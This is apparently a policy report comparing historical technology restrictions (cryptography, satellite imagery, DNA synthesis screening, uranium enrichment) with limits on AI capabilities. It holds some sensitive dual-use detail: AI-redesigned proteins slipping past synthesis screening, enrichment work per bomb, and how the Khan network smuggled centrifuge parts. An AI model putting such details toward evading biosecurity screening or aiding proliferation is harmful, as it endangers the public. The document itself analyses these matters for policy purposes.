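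In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, with NSA participation, proposed a compromise. Researchers would voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, and it could ask for changes. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Academics remained free to publish without asking the NSA, and open research kept growing.

In 2026 the agency had far fewer people to persuade. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three complied, but two anonymous sources in a Reuters story said that they had (*US NSA weighing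 restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026).

Reuters' sources also described proposals for security clearances, limits on what commercial users could do, and a right for the NSA to see significant findings first. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it, a risk similar to the one Davida faced. The NSA disputes that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 8 December).

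In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, but they did not announce a pause. Anthropic had disclosed more in July, when its *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, so publishing them carried less risk.

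Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts this kind of care about disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the two AI companies cited the same argument in their statement.

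The timing supports Goldwasser's concern. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, and most organisations have fewer engineers to spare. A rival could therefore find the same weaknesses before the repairs are complete. Secrecy still helps if it delays an attack by even a few weeks, but defenders lose some of that time if the pause also stops them from studying the problem.

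In the 1990s, the government used export rules to limit the spread of strong encryption, whereas in 2026 it wants everyone to adopt stronger encryption quickly and is trying to restrict research into breaking the old kind. These restrictions may still exclude people who are developing the stronger encryption. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that its new safeguards may block some work on cryptographic design and number theory. Anthropic expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but cryptographers are a tiny share of its users.

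The safeguards apply even to customers Anthropic has already vetted for cybersecurity work. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, suspects that large companies such as Google and Oracle will negotiate exceptions, while small firms and independent researchers will not get them.

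## Satellite imagery: limits on sharpness, place and time

A satellite photograph is as easy to copy as an encryption program, but it loses much of its military value with age. An army that wants to hit a convoy needs to know where the convoy is now. This gave the US government options it did not have with supercomputers or ciphers. Since the 1970s, the government has limited how sharp civilian satellite images may be, which places they may show and how soon customers may receive them.

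### What one pixel covers

The *ground resolution* of an image is roughly the width of the patch of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. At 10-metre resolution, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills less than a tenth of a pixel and disappears, though runways, large ships and city blocks are still visible. At 1 metre, the car is a blob of about eight pixels, and an analyst can pick out single houses and parked aircraft. At 25 centimetres, it covers about 130 pixels, enough to tell a van from a saloon.

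L3Harris (2023), which makes satellite cameras, says that an image with 30-centimetre resolution shows the types and colours of vehicles, but shows an individual person only if they cast a distinctive shadow.

The resolutions that matter most in a war lie between these examples. In *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (2026), Theodore Kruczek, a radar analyst and former US Air Force officer, describes two of them. At 2 metres a viewer can see buildings but can't tell a tank from a truck, and at 10 metres a viewer can't distinguish a damaged building from the intact one next door.

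### The ten-metre limit

The first American civilian imaging satellite, Landsat 1, was launched in 1972 with a resolution of about 80 metres. In 1978 a secret directive from President Carter barred civilian satellites from producing images sharper than 10 metres. The limit had little effect at first, because even the improved Landsat of the 1980s had a resolution of only 30 metres.

France launched SPOT 1 in February 1986 and sold 10-metre images to anyone who would pay. Two months later, news organisations were using them to look at the burnt-out reactor at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union began selling 5-metre images in 1987, and in 1988 the Reagan administration dropped the American limit after ten years. No American company had yet built a satellite that the limit would have restricted.

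In 1992 Russia began selling 2-metre pictures from its spy satellites. The same year, Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which made it easier for private companies to get a licence for an imaging satellite. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issued the licences. A directive from President Clinton in March 1994 then allowed much sharper commercial images, and within weeks Lockheed had a licence for a 1-metre satellite. The satellite, named Ikonos, reached orbit in 1999.

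### Caps, shutters and a purchase order

Licences let the government be more selective than a flat ban did, for instance by capping the sharpness of the images a company sold. From 2000 it licensed satellites with a resolution of half a metre, on condition that most customers waited 24 hours for the sharpest images. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could see details of 41 centimetres. The US government could get the full images, but the satellite's owner had to coarsen them to 50 centimetres for ordinary buyers, which removed about a third of the pixels. In 2014 the Commerce Department moved the cap to 25 centimetres, after the old one had withheld a modest amount of detail for six years.

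Licences also contained a power called *shutter control*, which let the government order a company to stop collecting or selling images of an area for reasons of national security. Since the order would go to a satellite operator and not to a newspaper, it would be hard to challenge as censorship. The power has existed for more than thirty years, and according to *Blind Spots* (2026), from the journalism magazine CJR, the government has never formally used it. But companies know the government has this power when an official asks them for a favour.

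The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1996 bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those available from other countries. Officials set the limit at 2 metres and also applied it to the Palestinian territories. Kruczek notes that by 2012 the European firm Airbus and a South Korean supplier were both selling sharper images of Israel, but NOAA did not lower the figure to 0.4 metres until 2020. For at least those eight years, the limit therefore kept sharper images of Israel only from people who relied on American ones, though there were many of them because free online maps used American images.

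The US government imposed the most complete blackout by buying the images, without issuing an order. On 7 October 2001, the day American air strikes on Afghanistan began, a Pentagon mapping agency bought exclusive rights to every Ikonos image of the country, for an initial payment of about $1.9 million. Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could capture details of 1 metre, so news organisations and aid groups could not get equally sharp images elsewhere. Reporters Without Borders called the deal "disguised censorship", but there was no gag order to challenge in court. According to Kruczek, the blackout lasted about five months.

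It could not have worked for much longer. Eleven days after the contract began, a rival American company launched QuickBird, a satellite with a resolution of about 60 centimetres, and the company was selling its images the following year.

### The 2020 rule: conditions that expire

By 2020, foreign companies were selling so much satellite imagery that the Commerce Department rewrote its licensing rules to account for it. The new rules classify each satellite system by whether buyers can already get substantially the same data elsewhere.

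| Tier | Who already sells equivalent data | What the US government can impose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources the Commerce Department does not license, chiefly foreign companies | Basic conditions only, with no power to suspend collection |
| 2 | Only other American licence holders | Basic conditions, plus temporary orders to suspend or limit collection |
| 3 | Nobody | All of the above, plus extra temporary conditions, normally for one year and for three at most |

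This makes loosening the restrictions almost automatic. The limit on supercomputers stayed where it was until the president raised it, so every delay prolonged an outdated restriction. Under the 2020 rule, though, a special condition on a new kind of satellite lapses unless the Defense Department makes the case for it again. Once a foreign company sells equivalent data, the system belongs in Tier 1 and the main reason for restricting it is gone.

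The Israeli limit shows why the expiry dates matter. The law also tied that limit to what foreigners were selling, but NOAA had to change the number, and it did not do so for years.

In August 2023, three years after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department removed 39 temporary conditions from Tier 3 licences. Umbra, an American radar-satellite company, could then sell images at a resolution of 16 centimetres, compared with its previous limit of 25. IAPS uses similar reasoning when it advises AI developers to loosen access once open-weight models match a capability, though it sets no deadline.

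The rule has the awkward side effect of placing the strictest conditions on an American company that invents something, and lifting them soonest if a foreign competitor invents it too. The three-year maximum limits the damage, but that is a long time for a young company with one good product.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days of the war, journalists relied heavily on Planet Labs, a Californian company whose roughly 200 satellites photograph most of the world's land every day. Its pictures helped show that an American strike had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, killing about 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this, but a US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

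Planet then restricted the supply in three steps. On 6 March it announced that it would delay the release of new images of the Gulf by four days. Less than a week later it extended the delay to two weeks and added the whole of Iran. On 4 April it began indefinitely withholding images of the region dating back to 9 March, except for urgent needs or cases it judged to be in the public interest. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all imagery companies to do this voluntarily (Shakil (2026), for Reuters).

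Vantor, the other large American supplier, also restricted its images. It told CJR that it had received no explicit request and was following its own long-standing policy. Either way, the government did not need to invoke shutter control. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) notes that the government is these companies' largest customer. Planet's defence and intelligence business had grown by more than half in a year. For Tier 1 systems, requests and purchases are almost the only tools the government has left.

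In early July, Planet reopened access to some 250,000 images taken since 9 March, covering nearly 800 military sites in Iran, according to Кенер (2026) in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*. But at the end of November Militarnyi, summarising a New York Times opinion piece, said that access to Middle East images was only partly restored and that the restrictions during the year had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

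Foreign suppliers moved in quickly. Energy traders, insurers, shipping firms and news organisations took their business to European companies, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026). Airbus charged a few hundred dollars for a single sharp image. The European Union's Copernicus programme gave away Sentinel-2 satellite images at 10-metre resolution, which reporters combined with whatever else they could find.

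In the most extensive effort, Washington Post reporters took 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 imagery. They documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). This was far more than the US government had acknowledged.

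None of these sources fully replaced Planet, because few others photograph the same place every day. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works with public sources, told CJR that outside checks matter most in the first one to three days after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. A newspaper that has to order a picture from a reseller will often get it too late for that.

Iran probably lost less than the journalists did. It had satellite images of its own, and in 2024 it acquired a satellite that a Chinese firm had built and launched. In May the US government imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with imagery. SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported in September that Iran was also using Russian imagery. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from an American company.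 Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said competitors, including Chinese ones, had soon offered images of the same places.

The hold still has some justification. An enemy with two or three sources of imagery gains from a fourth, particularly one that passes over every day, and it is easier for the American government to ask a Californian company to withhold images than to put sanctions on a Chinese one. The length of the hold is harder to defend. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought a two-week delay would have solved the targeting problem, and guessed that officials held the images for longer because they were embarrassing. He dismisses the longer hold a little too quickly, since a radar station doesn't move in two weeks and a late picture can still show whether a missile hit it, although Iran was already publishing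 pictures of its own hits.

### Lasting and hiding

Many people expect narrow, temporary limits to last better than general ones, and the satellite cases support this only in the sense that the narrower limit stayed in force longer. The limit on images of Israel stood at 2 metres for about two decades, twice as long as the general 10-metre limit. It covered one small market, so American companies had little reason to spend money fighting it. But it stayed in force long after it had stopped hiding much. Congress also set no end date, so the limit was narrow in place but not temporary.

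Whether a limit hides anything has depended more on the number of sellers than on the limit's scope. The 2001 Afghan purchase was narrow and short, and it worked because only one satellite's images had to be bought. The 2026 hold was also confined to one region and, officially, to one war, but images began to get out almost at once because the sellers were in a dozen countries. Buying every image, as in 2001, would have been prohibitively expensive.

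A blackout can also increase the number of sellers. Kelevitch argues that Gulf governments learned from the war that a supplier can switch off borrowed imagery, and that this helps explain Saudi Arabia's August defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan, which both have imaging satellites. The United Arab Emirates already had five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, in full operation from June. This independence is limited, because the Emirati satellites came from a joint venture with Iceye, a Finnish company subject to European export rules.

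Short delays have a better record than long blackouts, mainly because they restrict less. On 26 May the US government asked the European Union to hold back images from two Copernicus missions for 24 hours, according to a decision the Council of the EU (2026) adopted in July. The delay covers one area in the Sea of Oman, on the approach to the Strait of Hormuz, and everyone can get the images a day later (Geoawesome, 2026). A ship at 12 knots travels more than 500 kilometres in that time, so a day-old image is little use for targeting it, though Iran could still look for a newer one elsewhere.

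Most civilian users can tolerate such a delay. *Eye in the sky* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that in October, Sentinel-2 images revealed 19 transfers of oil and other energy cargoes between ships off the Omani coast on a single day. Under an indefinite hold like Planet's, nobody outside the programme would have seen the images.

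## Gene synthesis: open sale with checks on orders and customers

A biologist who needs a gene can paste its sequence into a company's website and receive the DNA by post. Companies treat most orders like those for any other laboratory supply. A few orders are for sequences that resemble parts of dangerous pathogens or toxins, and many companies fill those only after checking that the customer has a legitimate use for them. This restriction covers a small part of the product line, whereas the sharpness limits on satellite images affected nearly every buyer. Gene synthesis is therefore the closest older parallel to capability confinement, such as the vetting of users for the biology features of Anthropic's Mythos.

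### How a company screens an order

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, which come in four types, written A, C, G and T. The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* explains that synthesis companies use chemicals or enzymes to build DNA from scratch, whereas living cells copy existing chains. Customers might use it to make vaccines, diagnostic tests or enzymes for washing powder. Companies sell RNA, a close chemical relative, in the same way, and official documents call both *synthetic nucleic acids*.

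A genetic sequence is as easy to copy as an encryption program, but it has no biological effect until someone makes the molecule, and most laboratories depend on a supplier to make it. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls screening "a critical point of control" because synthesis is when a digital design becomes physical material.

Screening starts with software that compares the order with a database of *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Many matches are harmless because safe organisms share genes with their dangerous relatives. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guidance on the 2024 US rules therefore lets providers exempt sequences that pose no known risk of disease or poisoning.

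If the match still looks worrying, a trained biologist examines it and the company checks the customer. It may ask what the DNA is for and confirm that the customer's institution exists and does that kind of work. A vaccine laboratory can pass this check and receive the DNA. If the answers aren't convincing, the company can refuse the order and report it to the authorities.

### From a voluntary protocol to research funding

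In 2002 scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that gene synthesis could be misused. Companies reacted before the government did. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s and gene suppliers then formed consortia. The best known, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, agreed on a common protocol in 2009. Its members screen both the sequences and the customers who order them.

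The US government published its first screening guidance in 2010, as voluntary good practice. It revised the guidance in 2023, partly because laboratories can now convert RNA into DNA and back, which made it pointless to check only one of them, according to the Federal Register notice (2023). ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a US health department page, explains that the new version also recommended that everyone who handles a sequence of concern keep a record when they pass it on.

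In April 2024 the White House tried a stronger measure. Under OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which stemmed from President Biden's executive order on AI, laboratories with federal life sciences grants would have to buy from suppliers that followed its screening rules. The government did not have to regulate the suppliers directly, because American universities depend on federal grants and few suppliers would want to lose them as customers.

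Suppliers vouched for their own compliance, either by posting a statement on a public website or by giving one to the customer and the funding agency, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024). Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, a member of the consortium, has such a statement on its *Sequence Screening* page and promises to update the page as soon as possible if it stops complying.

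The first requirements were to start on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump issued an executive order directing agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement took 18 months, during which suppliers did not know what the government would require.

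### Two tests

In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 sent them. The providers broke no law, and a fragment is not a virus. Still, the test covered the whole process, including the check on the customer, and the result looks like a clear failure.

The second test covered only software. Conventional screening checks whether a sequence resembles known threats, but AI can now redesign a protein so that its sequence looks quite different while the protein may still do the same thing. In a study published in Science in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used AI to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs.

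Before the developers updated their software, one of the four programs flagged only 23% of the redesigned versions. Afterward, the programs flagged 72% on average, and 97% of the versions that computer models rated most likely to keep their harmful function. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. They warned the developers before publishing, as security researchers do with software flaws, and restricted the sensitive data to vetted scientists.

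The fix deals with altered versions of known proteins. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it is harder to predict whether a newly designed protein will be dangerous when it isn't based on a known threat. A database of known threats doesn't help much with that.

### What a leaky screen is still good for

After the first test, voluntary screening is easy to criticize because a company can choose not to screen. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, argues that participation must become mandatory and the technology must improve.

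Supporters reply that imperfect screening still makes misuse slower and more expensive, and that it creates records. A customer who gives a name, an address and a payment method leaves evidence, even if the order looked harmless at the time. An open letter in June 2026 made this argument for compulsory screening and record-keeping: "Awareness of traceability itself deters misuse." FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The AI companies have an interest here, since checks by DNA suppliers add a second barrier behind their own safeguards at someone else's expense.

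The argument that records deter people is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the people who decided not to place an order. Deterrence also works only at companies that keep records, and a company that skips screening may well skip record-keeping too. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep voluntary screening while there is nothing better, and an even stronger reason to make record-keeping compulsory.

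### The firm that screens and the rival that does not

Screening a DNA order costs little unless the software flags it. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) identifies the main expense as the review of flagged or ambiguous orders, which requires highly skilled people. Suppose a company takes 10,000 orders a month and its software flags 1% of them. If each flagged order takes an expert an hour to review, the company needs 100 hours of expert time a month, and 100 orders arrive later. A competitor that doesn't screen avoids both the expense and the delay.

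A rival that doesn't screen also gets most of the benefit, because preventing an epidemic protects everyone. RAND warns that this can gradually make even firms that see the value of screening less willing to do it.

This helps explain why large synthesis companies are asking for regulation, whereas computer makers and software exporters spent years trying to get rid of theirs. Many of the large synthesis companies already pay for screening, and a law would make their competitors pay too. Strict rules might also protect them from smaller rivals, because a big company can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists such regulatory capture among the risks of legislation, while AEI argues that uniform standards would help prevent it.

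Screening also costs customers money and delays their orders. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and it wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate buyers to get (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). These aims conflict slightly. Researchers outside universities and established firms are probably the most likely to notice, because a supplier can confirm a well-known institution in minutes but may take much longer to confirm an independent laboratory.

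### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The new policy still works through federal research money, but suppliers can no longer just vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening services ("screeners"). The table draws on CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* and *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation.

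| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length screened | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, with a change planned for October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Who vouches for a supplier | The supplier | NIST verifies the screener, and the health department publishes a list of approved suppliers |
| Who reports suspicious orders | The supplier | The screener reports flagged orders, and the supplier reports concerns it cannot resolve |
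| Synthesis machines in the customer's laboratory | Checks when the manufacturer sells one | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes effect in phases until October 2027. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and may be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to monitor what their staff buy.

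The policy does not bind anyone who takes no federal money. Companies, private laboratories and individuals without such funding can still buy from any supplier, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt, whose MIT group ran the 2023 test, pointed out this limit but welcomed the policy and hopes it will push suppliers to screen everyone, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in Science. That could happen, since one procedure for all customers may be simpler to run than two. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work it must do in a short time.

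Only Congress can set rules for the whole American market. Two bipartisan bills were before it in November, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants sponsors to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. A law would also be harder to undo than an executive policy, as the fate of the 2024 framework showed.

Britain has only guidance on screening, which the government published in October 2024 and describes as voluntary. By August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would make suppliers check customers and report worrying orders, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). Officials had already invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, to present a cost-benefit study of screening, a minister said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).

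The European Union is further along, though it had no law in force either. The European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act with common screening rules, arguing that uneven national rules raise costs, put some competitors at a disadvantage and weaken prevention. The proposal covers certain high-risk products and the machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The Centre for Future Generations still described it as a proposal in August 2026.

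Foreign supply may weaken these checks less than it weakened the limits on satellite images. A federally funded American laboratory has to buy its DNA from an approved supplier, wherever that supplier is based, so a foreign company that wants those customers has to screen. Hopkins suggests that access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. A company that doesn't want American customers would not have this reason to screen.

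### When the customer owns the machine

These checks work best when customers have to order DNA from someone else. A *benchtop synthesiser* makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so once a laboratory owns one, no outside company has to see a sequence before the machine makes it. Researchers like these machines because they don't have to wait for deliveries, and the US government cited their spread as another reason for revising its guidance in 2023.

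The 2024 framework put a check on the sale of the machine, from which the manufacturer learns who the buyer is but not what the buyer will make three years later. Under the November 2026 policy, a verified screener must also, in effect, approve every job before the machine starts, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST must verify. This restores some of the oversight a supplier has over a mail order.

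But the manufacturer has to build this check into equipment that someone else owns, much as browser makers in the 1990s put restricted encryption on their users' computers. A synthesis company can change its screening overnight for every order, while changing the check on machines in thousands of laboratories takes longer and depends on their owners.

The policy also applies only to new machines. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines laboratories already have. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but does not require it. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against a pandemic whatever its origin.

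## Uranium enrichment: a restriction that has largely lasted

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of the metal that most readily sustains a nuclear chain reaction. The same machines can make lightly enriched uranium for power stations and highly enriched uranium for bombs. Governments have restricted enrichment since the 1940s, and few countries do it today. The limits on supercomputers, encryption and sharp satellite images all loosened as the technology spread, but enrichment is the best counterexample to the idea that every such restriction is bound to fail.

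### From reactor fuel to bomb material

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about 1% heavier. Plants separate the two in gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. The heavier molecules drift outwards, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, a plant passes it through many in turn.

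Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). Most of it goes into the early stages, when the plant still has to move a lot of unwanted uranium-238. The quantities in the table come from the World Nuclear Association, and the last column is calculated with the standard formula for separative work.

| Share of uranium-235 | Main use | Yield from one tonne of natural uranium | Share of the work for weapons-grade already done |
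|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5% | Power reactors | 120–130 kg | About 80% (at 5%) |
| About 20% | Research reactors | 26 kg | More than 90% |
| 90% or more | Weapons | 5.6 kg | 100% |

A year's fuel for one large reactor takes about 140,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its benchmark for the material needed for one bomb. Producing that much in uranium enriched to 90% takes a little under 6,000 SWU, so a plant that can fuel a single reactor could instead produce enough for more than 20 bombs a year. This is why governments focus more on enrichment than on mines. They also restrict the plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, because plutonium is the other material used to make bombs.

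Enrichment plants used to be hard to hide. The early ones pushed the gas through porous barriers, which took about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU. Modern centrifuges need about 50, so a plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year would use about as much electricity as 30 American homes. Commercial plants are still conspicuous, and Zhang (2026) follows the construction of Chinese ones in satellite images. But nobody outside North Korea could be sure the plant at Yongbyon existed until the government showed it to visitors in 2010, and the country probably has at least one more.

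### From monopoly to treaty

The United States began by giving a new civilian commission a government monopoly on atomic research and development, under the Atomic Energy Act that President Truman signed on 1 August 1946 (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). Congress was willing to share information about industrial uses with other countries only once there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive uses (Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946)).

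The new law cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the wartime bomb. The British government decided in 1947 to make its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, had tested one in 1949. Secrecy therefore delayed an ally longer than it delayed the main rival. Both countries used plutonium in their first bombs, so a monopoly on enrichment alone would not have stopped them.

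In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Congress rewrote the law the following year. The 1954 Act allowed private companies to own reactors under licence and the government to help other countries build them. With later amendments, it is still the basis of American nuclear regulation, according to the National Academies' *The McMahon Act*.

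The IAEA opened in 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the countries with weapons would pursue disarmament. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), inspectors rely mainly on accounting, which means they track all the nuclear material in a country and use seals, cameras and visits to check that none has gone missing.

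India showed the weakness of this arrangement in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under its guidelines, members should encourage shared plants instead of national ones, and sell enrichment technology only to buyers who accept limits on how far they enrich uranium.

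Shared plants can supply fuel without spreading the technology. France ran one called Eurodif, whose other owners were Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran. These partners were entitled to some of the enriched uranium but could not see how the plant made it. Customers of a hosted AI model are in much the same position, since they get its answers but not its weights. They also run the same risk of losing their supply. France restricted Iran's access to its share of the uranium, which gave Iran a reason, or at least a good excuse, to want its own plant.

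### Thirty-one, fourteen and nine

In January 2026, 31 countries had working power reactors (IAEA, *In Operation & Suspended Operation*, 2026). Only 14 had significant enrichment plants in 2024 (Friess, Kütt and colleagues, *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*). That count includes an idle plant in Japan and one in Argentina that may not be producing anything. Nine countries have nuclear weapons (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026).

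Of the countries with power reactors, 19 have no enrichment plant and 24 have no nuclear weapons. Six countries, including Germany, Brazil and the Netherlands, have enrichment plants but no nuclear weapons.

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. He was arguing for a test ban, so this was more a warning than a neutral forecast, but it was not a fringe view. Five countries had tested a bomb by the end of 1964. In the 62 years since, only four more have acquired nuclear weapons and kept them. South Africa built a few but later dismantled them.

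Export controls and inspections don't fully explain why the restriction has largely lasted. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection, and Sweden dropped its weapons programme largely by its own choice. Still, a government that needs ten years and a lot of money to build a bomb has more time to change its mind.

### The Khan network

The worst known leak began in the Netherlands, where the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the 1970s for a supplier to Urenco, a European enrichment company. Khan used stolen centrifuge designs and a group of European suppliers to build the plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's first bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. He then used similar contacts to sell the technology to other countries.

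Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs at a meeting in a Dubai hotel in 1987, according to openDemocracy. They struggled to buy the parts and build centrifuges themselves, and in 1993 went back to the network for complete machines and components. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*.

Libya, the network's most ambitious customer, bought $100 million worth of technology over ten years, including designs for a warhead. A Malaysian company agreed to make thousands of precision aluminium parts, of 14 kinds, for the order (Dawn). The network shipped goods through countries with weak export laws, using false papers about the final buyer (Wilson Center, *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*).

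In October 2003, investigators diverted a Libya-bound German ship carrying centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its programme two months later, before it had a working plant. The A. Q. Khan network, which supplied the parts, had been exporting for about 16 years. Laufer (2005) cautions in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that nobody outside the network knows everything it sold.

Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan for part of that time. In the Los Angeles Times article *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, nonproliferation expert George Perkovich said he could not see what they had gained by waiting, since Iran got centrifuge equipment in the meantime. The agencies did learn enough to find the Malaysian factory and the ship. Arresting Khan earlier might have left the suppliers in business, but it might also have prevented much of Iran's enrichment programme. RUSI says Iran has since developed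 at least ten models of centrifuge.

The network did serious damage, but it had only three known customers, and one of them failed. Even with stolen designs, a buyer needed special metals, precise machining, thousands of parts and years of practice.

### Why it lasted, and the price

Most countries lose little by not enriching uranium. Enrichment accounts for only about 5% of the cost of nuclear electricity, and for years the world has had more enrichment capacity than it needs, so a country can buy fuel more cheaply than it can make it. Four companies, all wholly or partly owned by governments, had more than 99% of that capacity in 2022, and they have no commercial reason to lobby for new competitors. American computer makers and software firms, by contrast, had a commercial reason to oppose export controls, because they were losing customers to them.

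The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on this restriction during most of the Cold War. Neither wanted more nuclear powers, even among its own allies. So a buyer that one refused could not simply turn to the other, the way customers for satellite images could turn to France.

The arrangement has never been fair. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers and is meant to keep every other country from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The promised disarmament has reversed, at least for now. Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

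Inspection is intrusive too, and a government can stop cooperating. Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement, but the United States left the agreement in 2018. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, which takes about 98% of the work needed to reach weapons-grade. Its stock of highly enriched uranium more than doubled in the year to February 2025, to 275 kg.

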